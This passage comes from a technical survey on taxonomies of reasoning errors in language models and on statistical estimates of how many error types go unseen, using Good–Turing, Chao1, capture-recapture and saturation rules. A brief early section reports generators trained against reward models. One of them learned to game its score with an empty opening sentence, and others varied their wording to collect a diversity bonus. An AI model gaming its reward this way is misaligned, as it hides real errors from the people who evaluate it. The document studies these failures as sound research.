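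Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produces such errors because the underlying model is too small. The scoring may also contribute. A program classifies a rewritten step as correct or wrong by comparing its wording, nouns, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. A step that only omits a condition check can match the reference closely, so the program may count it as correct. The generator then loses a point for an error that the reward model might have missed.

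BiasScope's loop could be adapted to search for flaws. The teacher would insert candidate flaws into correct solutions instead of adding superficial features to wrong ones, and the loop would add a flaw to its list if the judge kept accepting the damaged solutions. The teacher could then describe new flaws based on the judge's mistaken explanations. People or a formal checker would have to confirm each flaw, because a teacher with the same blind spot as the judge might misjudge whether a step is sound.

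### Repeated tricks and artificial errors

An attacker has little incentive to vary its tricks. In the scheme by Juneja and colleagues, the hundredth success with one trick is rewarded as much as the first, at least until the reward model learns to catch it, so they add a bonus for varied output. Removing the bonus lowered the guided model's accuracy from 85.2 to 80.9 percent. But the bonus applies to the text, and a generator can vary its wording without changing the mechanism. A model that Tiwari and colleagues trained against a Qwen reward model ended up writing the same empty opening sentence for every problem. That sentence contained no error and got the top score. Researchers should therefore count the separate mechanisms behind an attacker's successes rather than the number of successes.

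Generated errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. After a natural mistake, a model usually continues consistently from the wrong result, while a planted error often contradicts the question or the steps around it. In tests by Tiwari and colleagues, changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution created many such contradictions and caused the largest drop in score for both models. A judge could do well on errors like these by looking for mismatches and still miss an argument that is consistent but invalid.

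Generated errors can still be useful for training. The reward model by Juneja and colleagues agreed with human labels better than its competitors on a sample from PRM800K, a large set of model-written solutions with a human label on each step.

Attacks also give no information about how common an error is. The number of missed errors of one type per 1,000 steps is

f × a,

where f is how often the type occurs in 1,000 natural steps and a is the share of those cases that the judge accepts. An attack or an intervention can estimate a, provided the generated errors resemble natural ones, but f has to come from natural solutions. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of one flaw that occurs once in 1,000 steps, and 10 percent of another that occurs 20 times. The first looks much worse in an attack, but it leads to 0.9 missed errors per 1,000 steps and the second to 2.

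Neither number is known for unchecked theorem conditions. The examples show that models make this error and that a trained reward model can accept it. An experimenter could estimate a by altering sound proofs that use a theorem so that one of its conditions fails. Estimating f would require checking the theorems cited in a sample of ordinary solutions.

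## What does the "other" category say about types not yet seen?

Reading, clustering and attacks can each show that a particular type is missing from a taxonomy. Developers also want to know how many types are missing in total. The residual category, usually labeled "other", is the natural place to look. Ecologists use the number of species a survey found only once or twice to estimate how many it missed. The same methods work for error types, but the results depend heavily on how annotators use the residual category.

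### When "none of the above" means "no error"

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studied language models that solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. GPT-5 graded the solutions for four types of error: logic, assumption, creativity (a fundamentally wrong strategy), and algebra or arithmetic. The prompt also offered "None of the above" for solutions with none of these errors. A solution with a fifth type of error would get the same label as a flawless one, and the paper treats solutions without a listed error as error-free.

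Broad named types can hide new errors too. The paper's main finding is Tool-Induced Myopia, the researchers' term for a model's tendency to replace parts of a proof with computation when it has an interpreter. One problem was to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers for each starting number up to a bound. It found the sets that start at 1, 2 and 6, and took this as strong evidence that no others exist. The answer is right (for the last set, 6·9 + 7·8 = 10·11), but a search up to a bound does not rule out larger starting numbers.

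Fatahi Bayat and colleagues identified the habit of generalizing from a few checked cases by comparing the same models with and without the interpreter. Two of the researchers looked for it in 70 solutions that had correct answers but did badly on other measures, and found it in 54 percent. The counts of the four error types show only that logic, assumption and creativity errors became more common in nearly all models when they had the interpreter, while arithmetic errors became rarer. Each label is defensible, since generalizing from a few cases is an unjustified leap, but nobody could tell from the counts that a single habit might explain much of the increase. One could object that this is an old mistake and only its cause is new. The list would then need a narrower type under "logic" rather than a fifth category.

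### Designing a residual category

On the grading form, annotators should mark whether a solution contains an error before they choose a type. The first question needs a "cannot tell" option, because doubtful cases will otherwise fill up the "other" category. If there is an error, annotators should compare it with the definitions of the named types and choose "other" only if none of them fits. They should then quote the faulty step and describe the mistake in free text, because reviewers cannot sort these errors later from a count alone.

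Annotators also need a way to report that an error fits its category poorly. If a solver uses a theorem without checking its conditions, most annotators using the five-type list by Zhang and colleagues would probably choose "logical error" or "knowledge error" and leave "other" empty. If the form also asks how well the chosen type's definition fits the error, reviewers can read the poor fits together with the "other" cases.

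Several small "other" categories, like those in the list by Wang and colleagues, show roughly where a taxonomy is weak, but examples of a new type can be split between them. One annotator might put an unchecked condition under "other" in logic, and another under "other" in knowledge. Reviewers should therefore pool all the "other" categories before looking for new types.

The size of a residual category is hard to interpret. A large one may hold vague notes and false alarms, as the 14 percent of noise in GRACE probably does. An empty one may mean that the list is complete or that annotators prefer named types to "other".

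Developers can distinguish these explanations by removing a known type from the list and having annotators relabel 100 errors of that type. If 20 go to "other" and 80 go to neighboring types, "other" catches only about a fifth of the errors that the list doesn't cover. If 3 percent of all errors are labeled "other", the true share of uncovered errors could then be 15 percent. The rate will differ between types, so developers should hide several in turn. The test probably overestimates how many uncovered errors reach "other", because someone has already noticed and named every type used in it.

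### An audit with 41,365 labels

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* describes a large search for errors outside a taxonomy. Its system, VERA (unrelated to Li and colleagues' VERA), checks how language models reason about security flaws in C and C++ code, such as use-after-free, where a program uses memory it has already released.

VERA requires the model to write its analysis as a record with four parts: the variables and operations involved, a trace of how each piece of memory changes state, a judgment on each kind of flaw, and a verdict. In one example, the model assumed that the function `cache_remove` releases an entry, but it only removes the entry from an index. The record lists this supposed release as a separate step, so it is easy to check against the code.

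The researchers derived eight error types from the definitions of the security flaws and the parts of the record. VERA has one check for each type. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model handles the questions that require interpretation.

To test the checks, the researchers wrote 13 mutation operators, procedures that each insert one kind of fault into a record. One adds a nonexistent variable, another deletes a step from the trace, and another reverses the verdict. VERA detected every inserted fault in the order of state changes and in the verdict, but only 53 to 68 percent of the faults in the list of variables and operations.

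Planted faults cannot show whether the list of types is complete, so the researchers also looked at natural errors. They sampled 3,000 unaltered records from six models. GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3 then described the errors in each record without a list to choose from. The three judges used 324 different labels a total of 41,365 times. The researchers matched 313 of the labels to the eight types, with these counts:

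| Type | What goes wrong | GPT-4.1 | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope Error | lists the wrong variables, operations or starting states | 2,775 | 1,688 | 5,182 |
| External Assumption | treats an unsupported claim about other code as fact | 421 | 874 | 2,972 |
| State Transition Error | applies a change to the wrong thing or in the wrong order | 1,537 | 1,278 | 1,208 |
| Alias Error | loses track of two names for the same memory | 141 | 108 | 1,091 |
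| Trace Incompleteness | skips a step | 3,026 | 3,004 | 4,088 |
| Path Fabrication | invents a route through the code or its conditions | 2,024 | 2,897 | 3,866 |
| Dead Code Reliance | relies on code that can never run | 21 | 28 | 336 |
| Verdict Inconsistency | reaches a verdict that contradicts the analysis | 152 | 422 | 2,205 |

The other 11 labels account for 21 occurrences. Eleven of these concern the output format, such as misnumbered steps. The other ten are of labels that appeared only once, including one for a mistake about a mutex, a lock that stops two threads from using the same data at the same time. The researchers consider these ten noise and conclude that the eight types cover more than 99.95 percent of the observed errors.

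### How complete are the eight types?

The 99.95 percent figure is a share of occurrences, so a few very common labels dominate it. GPT-4.1 and Mistral each reported an incomplete trace almost exactly once per record on average. Of the 324 labels, 11 (3.4 percent) matched none of the eight types.

The paper also doesn't report any check of whether the errors in this audit were real. DeepSeek flagged reliance on dead code 336 times, but almost no records failed VERA's own check for this error in a larger evaluation. That check detects only the simplest dead code, so DeepSeek may have found subtler cases, or many of its flags may be false alarms.

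A more basic problem is that the format limits which errors can appear. The record has places for variables, operations, states, paths and a verdict, and the eight types are mostly ways to fill these in wrongly. Judges who read the record will tend to describe faults in its parts, so a good match with the eight types is partly a result of the format.

Free-form explanations contain mistakes that the structured record has no obvious place for. When Claude Sonnet 5 explained its verdicts in ordinary prose, 44 percent of its responses cited outside knowledge, such as published security flaws, and 61 percent of those claims were wrong. In a structured record, a false citation might appear only indirectly, as an unsupported assumption or an operation that the code does not contain. The audit's findings therefore apply to errors in these records, not to errors in reasoning about code generally.

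The researchers also seem to have matched labels to types leniently. Path Fabrication covers paths that do not exist or that have the wrong conditions. But about 7,970 of its 8,787 occurrences (91 percent) are conditions that the judges found too vague, and only four are paths that don't exist in the record. Vagueness is a different fault from fabrication. If the researchers had given it its own type, the audit would have found a ninth type with thousands of examples.

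Another label, for an omitted guard, was placed under Trace Incompleteness. A guard is a test in the code that prevents a dangerous operation, such as "stop if this pointer is empty". Trace Incompleteness is defined as skipped state changes and missing links between steps, so an ignored guard fits it only loosely. A model that ignores a guard may report a flaw that the code already prevents, which is arguably a separate mechanism.

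The paper doesn't report how often two people would match the labels the same way, let alone two people from outside the project who could also answer "none of these".

The ten one-off labels deserve more attention than the researchers gave them. A single case is too little to establish a type, but it can be the first example of one. Mistakes about locks, for example, seldom matter for the memory and resource-handling flaws that the audit covered, but they could be common in analyses of bugs that arise when threads interfere with each other. The researchers see it as a sign of noise that DeepSeek produced eight of the ten labels, but DeepSeek produced half of all the occurrences in the audit, so about five of the ten would be expected from it anyway.

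### Estimating the missing mass

Types seen only once are also the best evidence about unseen types. The missing mass is the probability that the next error drawn belongs to an unseen type. It differs from the share of errors in "other", because someone has already seen those errors.

Reviewers have to sort the errors in "other" into types before they can estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next error belongs to a type not yet seen. Suppose that 25 of 500 errors are in "other". If all 25 have the same mechanism, the taxonomy lacks one fairly common type, and there is no reason to expect many more missing types. If they have 25 different mechanisms, the next error placed in "other" may well have a 26th.

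The usual estimate is the Good–Turing estimator,

missing mass ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of errors and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. To see why it works, set aside one of the n errors at random. Its type is absent from the rest only if it was the sole example of that type, and the probability of this is exactly f₁/n. The next error is in almost the same position, since its type also has to be absent from a random sample of about the same size.

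The Chao1 estimator gives the total number of types, including unseen ones, as

S + f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number of types seen and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. The second term estimates the number of unseen types, f₀. In a large random sample, the expected counts satisfy f₀ · 2f₂ ≥ f₁², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound on average, and it comes close to the true total if all the rare types are about equally common. It also assumes that there is a total to estimate, which would be false if new types kept appearing without end.

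Take a sample of 500 errors with 24 types, six of them seen once and three seen twice. The missing mass is 6/500, or 1.2 percent, and Chao1 gives 24 + 36/6 = 30 types, so about six are still unseen. The estimates change a lot if annotators label just a few errors differently:

| Labeling of the same 500 errors | S | f₁ | f₂ | Missing mass | Estimated types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 24 | 6 | 3 | 1.2% | 30 |
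| Two one-off types folded into common types | 22 | 4 | 3 | 0.8% | 24.7 |
| Three errors of common types given new names | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1.8% | 40.5 |

Two changed labels reduce the estimated number of unseen types from six to fewer than three. Annotators who force odd errors into the nearest type therefore make a taxonomy look more complete, because they shorten the list of types and lower the estimate of how many are missing. Annotators who invent a name for every variation have the opposite effect. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) addresses a similar problem in ecology, where errors in processing samples can produce "species" that appear once in the data but do not exist.

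The estimate also depends on chance. Another sample of 500 errors could easily contain three or nine one-off types instead of six, which would put the missing mass at 0.6 or 1.8 percent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the Good–Turing estimator's mean squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case, which for 500 errors means a typical miss of 3.5 percentage points. The error is usually smaller, but very low estimates are still uncertain. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can guarantee a small error relative to the missing mass without assumptions about how common the types are. An estimate of 0.02 percent therefore cannot by itself rule out a true value of 0.2 percent. Newer estimators, such as those in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), aim for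 less bias or a smaller squared error, but they would not correct bad labels.

### What the one-off labels imply for VERA

In VERA's audit, ten one-off labels among 41,365 occurrences give a missing mass of at least 0.024 percent, or about one error in 4,100. The figure is a minimum because some of the 313 matched labels may also have occurred only once, and any of those that are types of their own would add to f₁. On the other hand, some of the ten may not describe real errors. *NOVA* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems discover new knowledge, points out that if some finds are invalid, the Good–Turing estimate is only an upper bound on valid new finds.

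The estimator also assumes independent draws, but these labels are far from independent. Three judges read the same 3,000 records and together attached almost 14 labels to each on average. If two judges notice the same unusual mistake, a type with one natural example counts as seen twice, which lowers f₁. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 41,365 labels.

Counting by record partly avoids this problem. Ten one-off labels in 3,000 records suggest that reading 300 more would turn up about one new label that matches none of the eight types. The figure of 0.024 percent describes the same evidence but sounds much more reassuring. *NOVA* also notes that the estimate applies only to the process that produced the sample, which here means further records by the same models, about similar code, in the same format and read by the same judges. Ordinary prose explanations could contain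 many more new types.

### Estimating what two judges both missed

Good–Turing and Chao1 estimate unseen types. Researchers can use capture-recapture to estimate how many individual errors two judges both missed. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. With judges, each catch is the set of errors one judge found.

Suppose judge A finds a errors, judge B finds b, and m errors are on both lists. If B is as likely to catch an error that A found as one that A missed, then B's share of A's errors, m/a, should equal B's share of all N errors, b/N. This gives

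N ≈ ab/m.

The formula works only if the two judges' finds are independent. This condition can fail even if the judges never influence each other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 100 errors, of which 60 are obvious and 40 are subtle. Each judge has a 90 percent chance of catching an obvious error and a 10 percent chance of catching a subtle one. On average, each judge finds 58 errors, and 49 are on both lists. The formula gives 58²/49, or about 69 errors in total. The judges found 67 between them, so the formula implies that they missed about two, when they actually missed 33.

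Real judges overlap in this way too. On Hard2Verify, the five models in the largest panel missed far more of the same wrong steps than independent judges would have. But if one judge is good at arithmetic and the other at logic, few errors will be on both lists and the estimate will be too high. False alarms also raise the estimate, since the second judge is unlikely to repeat them. Someone therefore has to check the flags before making the estimate, and confirm that two reports about the same step describe the same mistake.

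The formula also works for lists of types. If each match in ErrorMap's rerun with a reworded prompt counts as one category, both lists have 17 types and share 15, so the estimated total is 17²/15, or 19.3. The two runs together found 19 types, so by this estimate almost none remain unseen. With only the 13 more convincing matches, the estimate is 22.2 types, of which the runs found 21. But the same model annotated the errors in both runs, so any type it tends to miss is probably missing from both lists, and the true total could be much higher.

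### Experience from software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' estimators to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. It treats each input as an animal in a survey and the input's path through the code as its species. Errors are too rare in most programs to serve as species. But if no input has caused a crash so far, any future crash must lie on an unseen path. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input takes a new path is therefore also an upper bound on the probability that it reveals an error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests treating mutants, which are copies of a program with one planted fault each, as the species, to estimate how many planted faults testing could eventually detect.

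Böhme used a fuzzer to test libjpeg-turbo, a library for image files. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths through the program, of which 447 were reached only once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 7 in every million further inputs would find a new path, or one every minute and a half.

After 12 hours, the Chao1 estimate was about 6,370 paths in total. That seems to have been about 18 percent too high, because after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The estimate after 24 hours was about 5,200, which was too low, since the fuzzer later found more paths. One possible reason for these errors is that the estimators assume the chance of finding each species stays the same during the survey, while this fuzzer concentrates on variations of inputs that have led to new paths. Annotators who look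 harder wherever they have just found something unusual break the same assumption, so an estimate of missing error types should come from a random sample rather than a targeted search.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to recognize unreliable estimates. Testers usually group inputs into units, such as 15 minutes of fuzzing, and record which parts of the program each unit reached. The length of the unit is arbitrary, so the estimated total number of reachable parts should hardly change if the tester uses 60 minutes instead. The paper reports that Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) found such estimates unreliable for planted faults because they varied with the choice of unit. Researchers could run the same check on error types by grouping errors by step, by solution and by problem, and comparing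 the estimated totals.

The same paper describes a plan to test 12 estimators on 100 generated programs for which the correct total is known. A similar test for reasoning would use a set of solutions with errors of, say, 40 known types. Annotators would use a list of 25 of these types, and researchers would compare the estimates with the true number.

Böhme also emphasizes that the estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors the detector can recognize. For written reasoning, the detector is a judge or a human annotator, and either can miss many errors. VERA's check found verdicts that contradict the analysis in 50 to 69 percent of the records, depending on the model that wrote them. In the audit, GPT-4.1 reported this error only 152 times in 3,000 records. Unless VERA's check is much too strict, GPT-4.1 missed most of the cases.

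GPT-4.1 sometimes detected that error, so the type at least appeared in its counts. A type that no annotator ever notices cannot be among the types seen once or twice. While collecting the 500 errors, the annotators might also have read 50 arguments that confuse "not equal" with "less than" and accepted every one. Those 50 would not be among the 500 errors, and the estimated missing mass would still be 1.2 percent.

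## Does a taxonomy stop growing when the data stay the same?

Suppose developers keep collecting errors from the same models on the same kinds of problem, and add a type to their taxonomy whenever an error fits none of the existing ones. The taxonomy can converge in two senses. The missing mass, which is the share of new errors that belong to unseen types, can shrink, or the number of types can stop rising. Even when the missing mass is shrinking, the number of types may keep rising for a long time.

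### A list without an end

Imagine an endless list of error types in which the k-th most common type has probability

p_k = c/k², with c = 6/π² ≈ 0.61,

so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The most common type accounts for 61 percent of errors, the second for 15 percent and the tenth for 0.6 percent. A sample of n errors lacks type k with probability (1 − p_k)ⁿ. The expected number of types in the sample is therefore the sum of 1 − (1 − p_k)ⁿ over all k, which is close to 1.38√n for large samples. The expected missing mass is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ, or about 0.69/√n.

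The table compares this list with one in which each type is half as common as the one before, and with one of 60 equally common types. Each cell gives the expected number of types seen and the missing mass.

| Errors read | Endless list, 1/k² | Endless list, each type half as common as the last | 60 equally common types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 types, 6.9% | 7 types, 1.4% | 49 types, 19% |
| 1,000 | 43 types, 2.2% | 10 types, 0.14% | 60 types, under 0.0001% |
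| 10,000 | 138 types, 0.69% | 14 types, 0.014% | 60 types, practically 0% |

After 100 errors, the finite list has the largest missing mass and so looks the least complete, but it is the only list that will eventually be completed. On the 1/k² list, the missing mass falls tenfold between 100 and 10,000 errors, while the number of types found rises tenfold.

Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007) collect the general results, many of which go back to Karlin, in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*. If there are infinitely many types with fixed probabilities, the number of types seen grows without limit, because every type turns up eventually. But the number of types per error read falls toward zero. Let R be the combined probability of all types except the J most common. A sample of n errors contains at most J of the common types and, on average, at most nR others, so the number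 of types per error averages at most J/n + R. R can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough J, and with J fixed, J/n shrinks toward zero as n grows. Beyond these two facts, the growth can follow almost any pattern.

The missing mass therefore shrinks toward zero for any fixed source of errors, whether the list of types is finite or endless, so its shrinking is no evidence that the list will end. The Chao1 estimate doesn't settle the matter either, because on the 1/k² list it rises with the sample, from 27 types after 100 errors to 276 after 10,000. Each estimate is roughly twice the number of types seen, about half of which have appeared only once.

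An endless list can still be useful. The 12 most common types on the 1/k² list cover 95 percent of errors, about 60 cover 99 percent, and about 600 cover 99.9 percent. A developer who wants to know how a model usually fails could stop at 12, but someone testing a judge for rare errors that it always accepts would need more of the list.

### Saturation and its critics

Qualitative researchers have dealt with the same question since 1967, when the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced grounded theory, a method of building categories from data instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They called a category saturated when further data no longer helped the researcher develop its properties. They expected the researcher to look for groups as different as possible before deciding that a category was saturated.

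Later writers changed the definition. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, distinguish four versions:

- Theoretical saturation, the original idea, concerns how fully the researcher has developed each category.
- Inductive thematic saturation means that no new codes or themes appear. (A code is a short label for a passage of data.)
- A priori thematic saturation means that the data contain enough examples of categories chosen in advance.
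- Data saturation means that new interviews repeat what earlier ones contained, often in the interviewer's judgment and before any formal analysis.

A taxonomy builder who stops when no new types appear is using the second version of saturation. A type can be saturated in this sense and still be poorly understood. For example, annotators who have filed 200 errors under "unjustified claim" and found no new type for a while may still not know whether those errors share a mechanism.

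Saunders and colleagues make two criticisms of saturation that also apply to error types. A claim of saturation is a prediction about unexamined data, based on the data already examined. It also follows directly from how the researcher coded the data, so it can't serve as an independent check on the coding. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Rahimi and Khatooni, 2024), a review of 33 articles and books, also describes saturation as subjective and dependent on context.

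Researchers have tried to make the idea measurable. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* lists several rules, including no new second-level themes in two consecutive interviews or focus groups, little or no change to the codebook (the list of codes with their definitions), and every code observed at least once. The last rule requires knowing how many codes there are.

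The first rule can end a search early by chance. On the 1/k² list, an annotator who has read 1,000 errors has seen about 43 types. The next two batches of 30 errors contain 1.3 new types on average, so the chance that they contain none is roughly one in four.

*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* describes a measure by Guest and colleagues, who coded a whole dataset and then looked for the point at which they had found 80 or 90 percent of its themes. The 1/k² list shows a flaw in this measure. The annotator finds 80 percent of the types in a sample of 10,000 errors after about 6,400 errors, and 80 percent of those in a sample of 100 after about 65. The 80 percent mark falls roughly two-thirds of the way through a sample of any size, so a researcher would always report 80 percent saturation before the end and never learn that the list is endless.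 If the list were finite and the sample large, the mark would stay at the same number of errors as the sample grew.

### The 100-trace guideline

Developers who test their own AI products have borrowed the term. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025, revised September 2026), Husain and Shankar recommend that a domain expert write open-ended notes on at least 30 traces. An AI agent then searches the remaining traces for likely examples of the failures in the notes, and the expert accepts or rejects its suggestions. The expert continues until new reviews no longer reveal new failure modes or change existing ones. Husain and Shankar suggest a working pool of roughly 100 diverse traces as a safeguard.

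A failure that occurs in 3 percent of traces has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 100. The chance is 63 percent for a failure in 1 percent of traces and about 10 percent for a failure in 0.1 percent. Choosing traces for diversity should improve these odds. Reading 100 traces is sensible for someone who wants to fix the most common problems in one product.

The procedure is less suited to finding missing types. An agent that looks for more examples of known failures will mostly return those, so the expert may reach saturation because of how the agent searched. Husain and Shankar also advise beginners to note only the first failure in each trace, since early mistakes cause later ones. This would undercount types that tend to occur late in a trace, such as a conclusion that ignores a correct derivation.

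### Grounded theory without people

In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole method with AutoTraceGT, a system that builds a codebook from agent trajectories. The codebook covers what agents do when they succeed or fail, not which errors a verifier accepts, but the system is a useful case because it has an explicit stopping rule, which Lu and colleagues tested in several ways.

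Language models do all of the coding, in three stages:

1. In open coding, a model reads one trajectory and divides it into episodes. For each episode it writes a label of two to five words, quotes a passage as evidence and adds a short memo. The label has to name a kind of behavior, such as "persists without adjusting strategy", and the prompt prohibits ready-made terms such as "hallucination".
2. In axial coding, a model groups the labels from a batch of 30 trajectories into categories and describes how the categories relate. It lists labels that fit nowhere as "underdeveloped" instead of forcing them into a category.
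3. In theoretical coding, which happens once at the end, a model picks a core category and writes an explanation of success and failure around it.

Between batches, another model compares the new categories with the codebook. It can add a new category, merge it into an existing one, split a category or flag a problem. Its instructions are to merge whenever a compatible category exists. The run stops after two consecutive rounds in which additions make up less than 20 percent of codebook actions.

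Repeated merging can put different kinds of error in one category. On SWE-agent, a collection of attempts to fix software, the first batch produced the category "edit application errors", with nine examples of edits that the system rejected or that immediately broke the code. By the tenth version of the codebook, the category had absorbed ten more proposals and contained 84 examples. Most of the proposals were near-duplicates, such as "misapplied edits" and "syntax-breaking edits", but "misdirected or speculative editing" was also merged because it led to the same kind of failure. A taxonomy of reasoning errors should keep these separate, because changing a file on a guess is a fault of reasoning, while getting the indentation wrong is a slip.

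### What the stopping rule measures

The paper's main text defines the quantity in the stopping rule as the number of categories added in a round, but the appendix treats it as a rate. A count below 0.2 would have to be zero, and Lu and colleagues report final values between zero and 0.2, so they must have used the rate.

The difference matters because a rate can stay low while the list keeps growing. Suppose every batch leads to 20 codebook actions, three of which add a category. The rate is 15 percent in every round, so the run stops as saturated, even though it would have kept adding three categories per batch.

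In 12 runs on SWE-agent, the median final rate was 0.056, or about one addition in 18 actions, and the highest was 0.167. Some of these lists were still growing when the runs ended. With a stricter threshold of 10 percent, GPT-4.1-mini needed seven more batches on average, or 210 more trajectories. Lu and colleagues report that the number of categories levels off during a run. But each curve ends where the stopping rule ended the run, so it can't show what further batches would have added.

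Because it stops early, AutoTraceGT reads only a small part of the data. The paper covers more than 7,500 trajectories, but GPT-5-mini needed only three batches to complete one codebook for Tau-Bench (customer service), four for Go-Browse (web browsing) and six for SWE-agent. That is 90 to 180 trajectories out of about 2,000 in each collection. Three batches is the minimum, because every category in the first batch is new. A behavior that occurs in one of every 200 trajectories has only a 36 percent chance of appearing at least once in 90 trajectories.

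Building the Tau-Bench codebook from 90 trajectories cost $0.74. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of batches, coding all 1,980 trajectories would cost about $16, so there is little financial reason to stop at 90.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the instruction to merge causes the saturation. They reran the later stages on SWE-agent with a prompt that gave adding and merging equal weight. The average rate of additions hardly changed (0.129 instead of 0.125) and the run still met the stopping rule, but the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20. They also switched off early stopping for this run, which may explain part of the increase.

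The two codebooks had a similarity of 0.957, compared with 0.923 for repeated runs of the original version and 0.791 for unrelated codebooks. This score compares the average embedding of each list, which a few extra categories barely change. The test shows that the rule doesn't depend on the merging instruction and that it gives the same signal for lists whose lengths differ by 30 percent.

Changing the model had a larger effect. Runs with Gemini 3 Flash on the same collection stopped after a median of four batches and produced a median of 11 categories. Both models reached saturation by the same rule, but one model's list was about half as long as the other's.

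The sampling method also affects the result. Lu and colleagues compared random sampling with three alternatives. One of these chose trajectories based on the existing codebook, which comes closest to the deliberate search for variety that Glaser and Strauss had in mind. This method left fewer rare categories and found about 99 percent of the total that Chao1 estimates, but it took longer to meet the stopping rule. Random sampling stopped soonest and produced codebooks of similar length, and Lu and colleagues kept it as a simple default. For someone looking for missing types, stopping later may be an advantage, because a search that keeps finding new behavior should take longer to saturate.

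### What the saturated lists missed

Human experts had written lists of failure types for three other collections of trajectories and explained what went wrong in each trajectory. Lu and colleagues ran AutoTraceGT with GPT-5-mini on the same trajectories, then used GPT-5 to judge which of the experts' types and explanations AutoTraceGT's categories covered.

| Collection | Human types | AutoTraceGT categories | Human types covered | Human explanations covered |
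|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 58.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 87.9% |

AutoTraceGT therefore missed roughly seven or eight of the 36 human types. The exact number is unclear because the percentages don't match the list lengths. For example, 75 percent of 15 types is not a whole number. For 42 percent of the GAIA trajectories, no category covered the experts' explanation.

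The judge was somewhat strict, so the real coverage may be higher. Two graduate students checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with each other on 87. Among those 87, they changed seven of the judge's non-matches to matches and only one match to a non-match.

In the other direction, 17 AutoTraceGT categories had no counterpart in the human lists. The same two students judged all 17 to be valid descriptions of behavior, and they agreed that 14 were related to failure. One, from GAIA, covers agents that announce a new plan and then carry on as before. The human list assigned each failure to one module, such as planning or action, so it had no category for a mismatch between two modules. Someone writing a proof can make a similar error by announcing an induction and never using the induction hypothesis.

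The human experts and AutoTraceGT each missed types that the other found. If about 12 types appear on both ALFWorld lists, capture-recapture estimates a total of 15 × 20/12, or 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two types would remain undiscovered at this granularity. As with two judges, the estimate is too low if people and language models tend to notice the same things.

Another experiment suggests that a saturated codebook can lack something useful. Lu and colleagues used codebooks to predict from the first half of a trajectory whether the agent would fail. They compared AutoTraceGT's saturated codebook with one that a model had written after seeing a few examples, and with the two combined. In 10 of 12 pairings of a model and a collection, the combination ranked failed trajectories above successful ones more reliably than either codebook alone. The codebook written from a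 few examples must have added information that the saturated one did not capture, though this may have been a finer description of known behavior rather than a new type.

Lu and colleagues write that experts coded about 500 trajectories per benchmark, but a table in their appendix lists 100 for ALFWorld and 50 each for GAIA and WebShop. The total of 7,500 fits the larger figure, since the other three collections contain 5,980, which leaves about 1,500 for these three. If the table is right, batches of 30 would use up a collection of 50 in two rounds, and the stopping rule cannot take effect before the third. The lists for GAIA and WebShop would then have ended because the data ran out. On ALFWorld, six test runs all stopped after four versions of the codebook, but four full batches would need 120 trajectories, more than the 100 in the table. Smaller batches could explain this, and Lu and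 colleagues did try batches of 10 and 20 during development. Until they clarify the numbers, the recall figures for GAIA and WebShop are weak evidence about what a saturated list misses.

### A list that can only grow

*Reasoning Jury* used a simpler procedure to build its taxonomy of 56 subcategories. Three models each generated 32 solutions per AIME 2026 problem, and Wang and colleagues' panel reported defects in them. One language model then processed the reported defects in three passes.

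The first pass, grow, shows the model the current taxonomy and a batch of defects from all three solvers. The model must keep every existing entry word for word and may add a new one only if a defect fits nothing on the list. The second pass, consolidate, merges near-duplicates and freezes the list. The third pass, assign, gives every defect one of the frozen labels.

Wang and colleagues write that the taxonomy converges as batches stop introducing new kinds of error. They don't report how many entries each batch added, so readers can't tell whether additions stopped, slowed or continued until the defects ran out. They present the taxonomy as a demonstration, not a validated standard.

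Catch-all entries could also stop the list from growing, whatever errors the data contain. The final list includes "other logical-reasoning error" and three similar entries. If the model created that entry during the first pass, every later logical error fitted something on the list, so the rule no longer allowed a new logical type. A procedure that adds types as it goes should keep catch-all entries off the list until the end.

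Defects from a fourth model, Nemotron 3 Super, may only appear to be an independent test. All 3,384 received a label, and they filled 54 of the 56 subcategories. The two empty subcategories were the "other" entries for computation and geometry. Only 35 defects, about 1 percent, went into the remaining two "other" entries. No subcategory contained exactly one defect, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would be zero.

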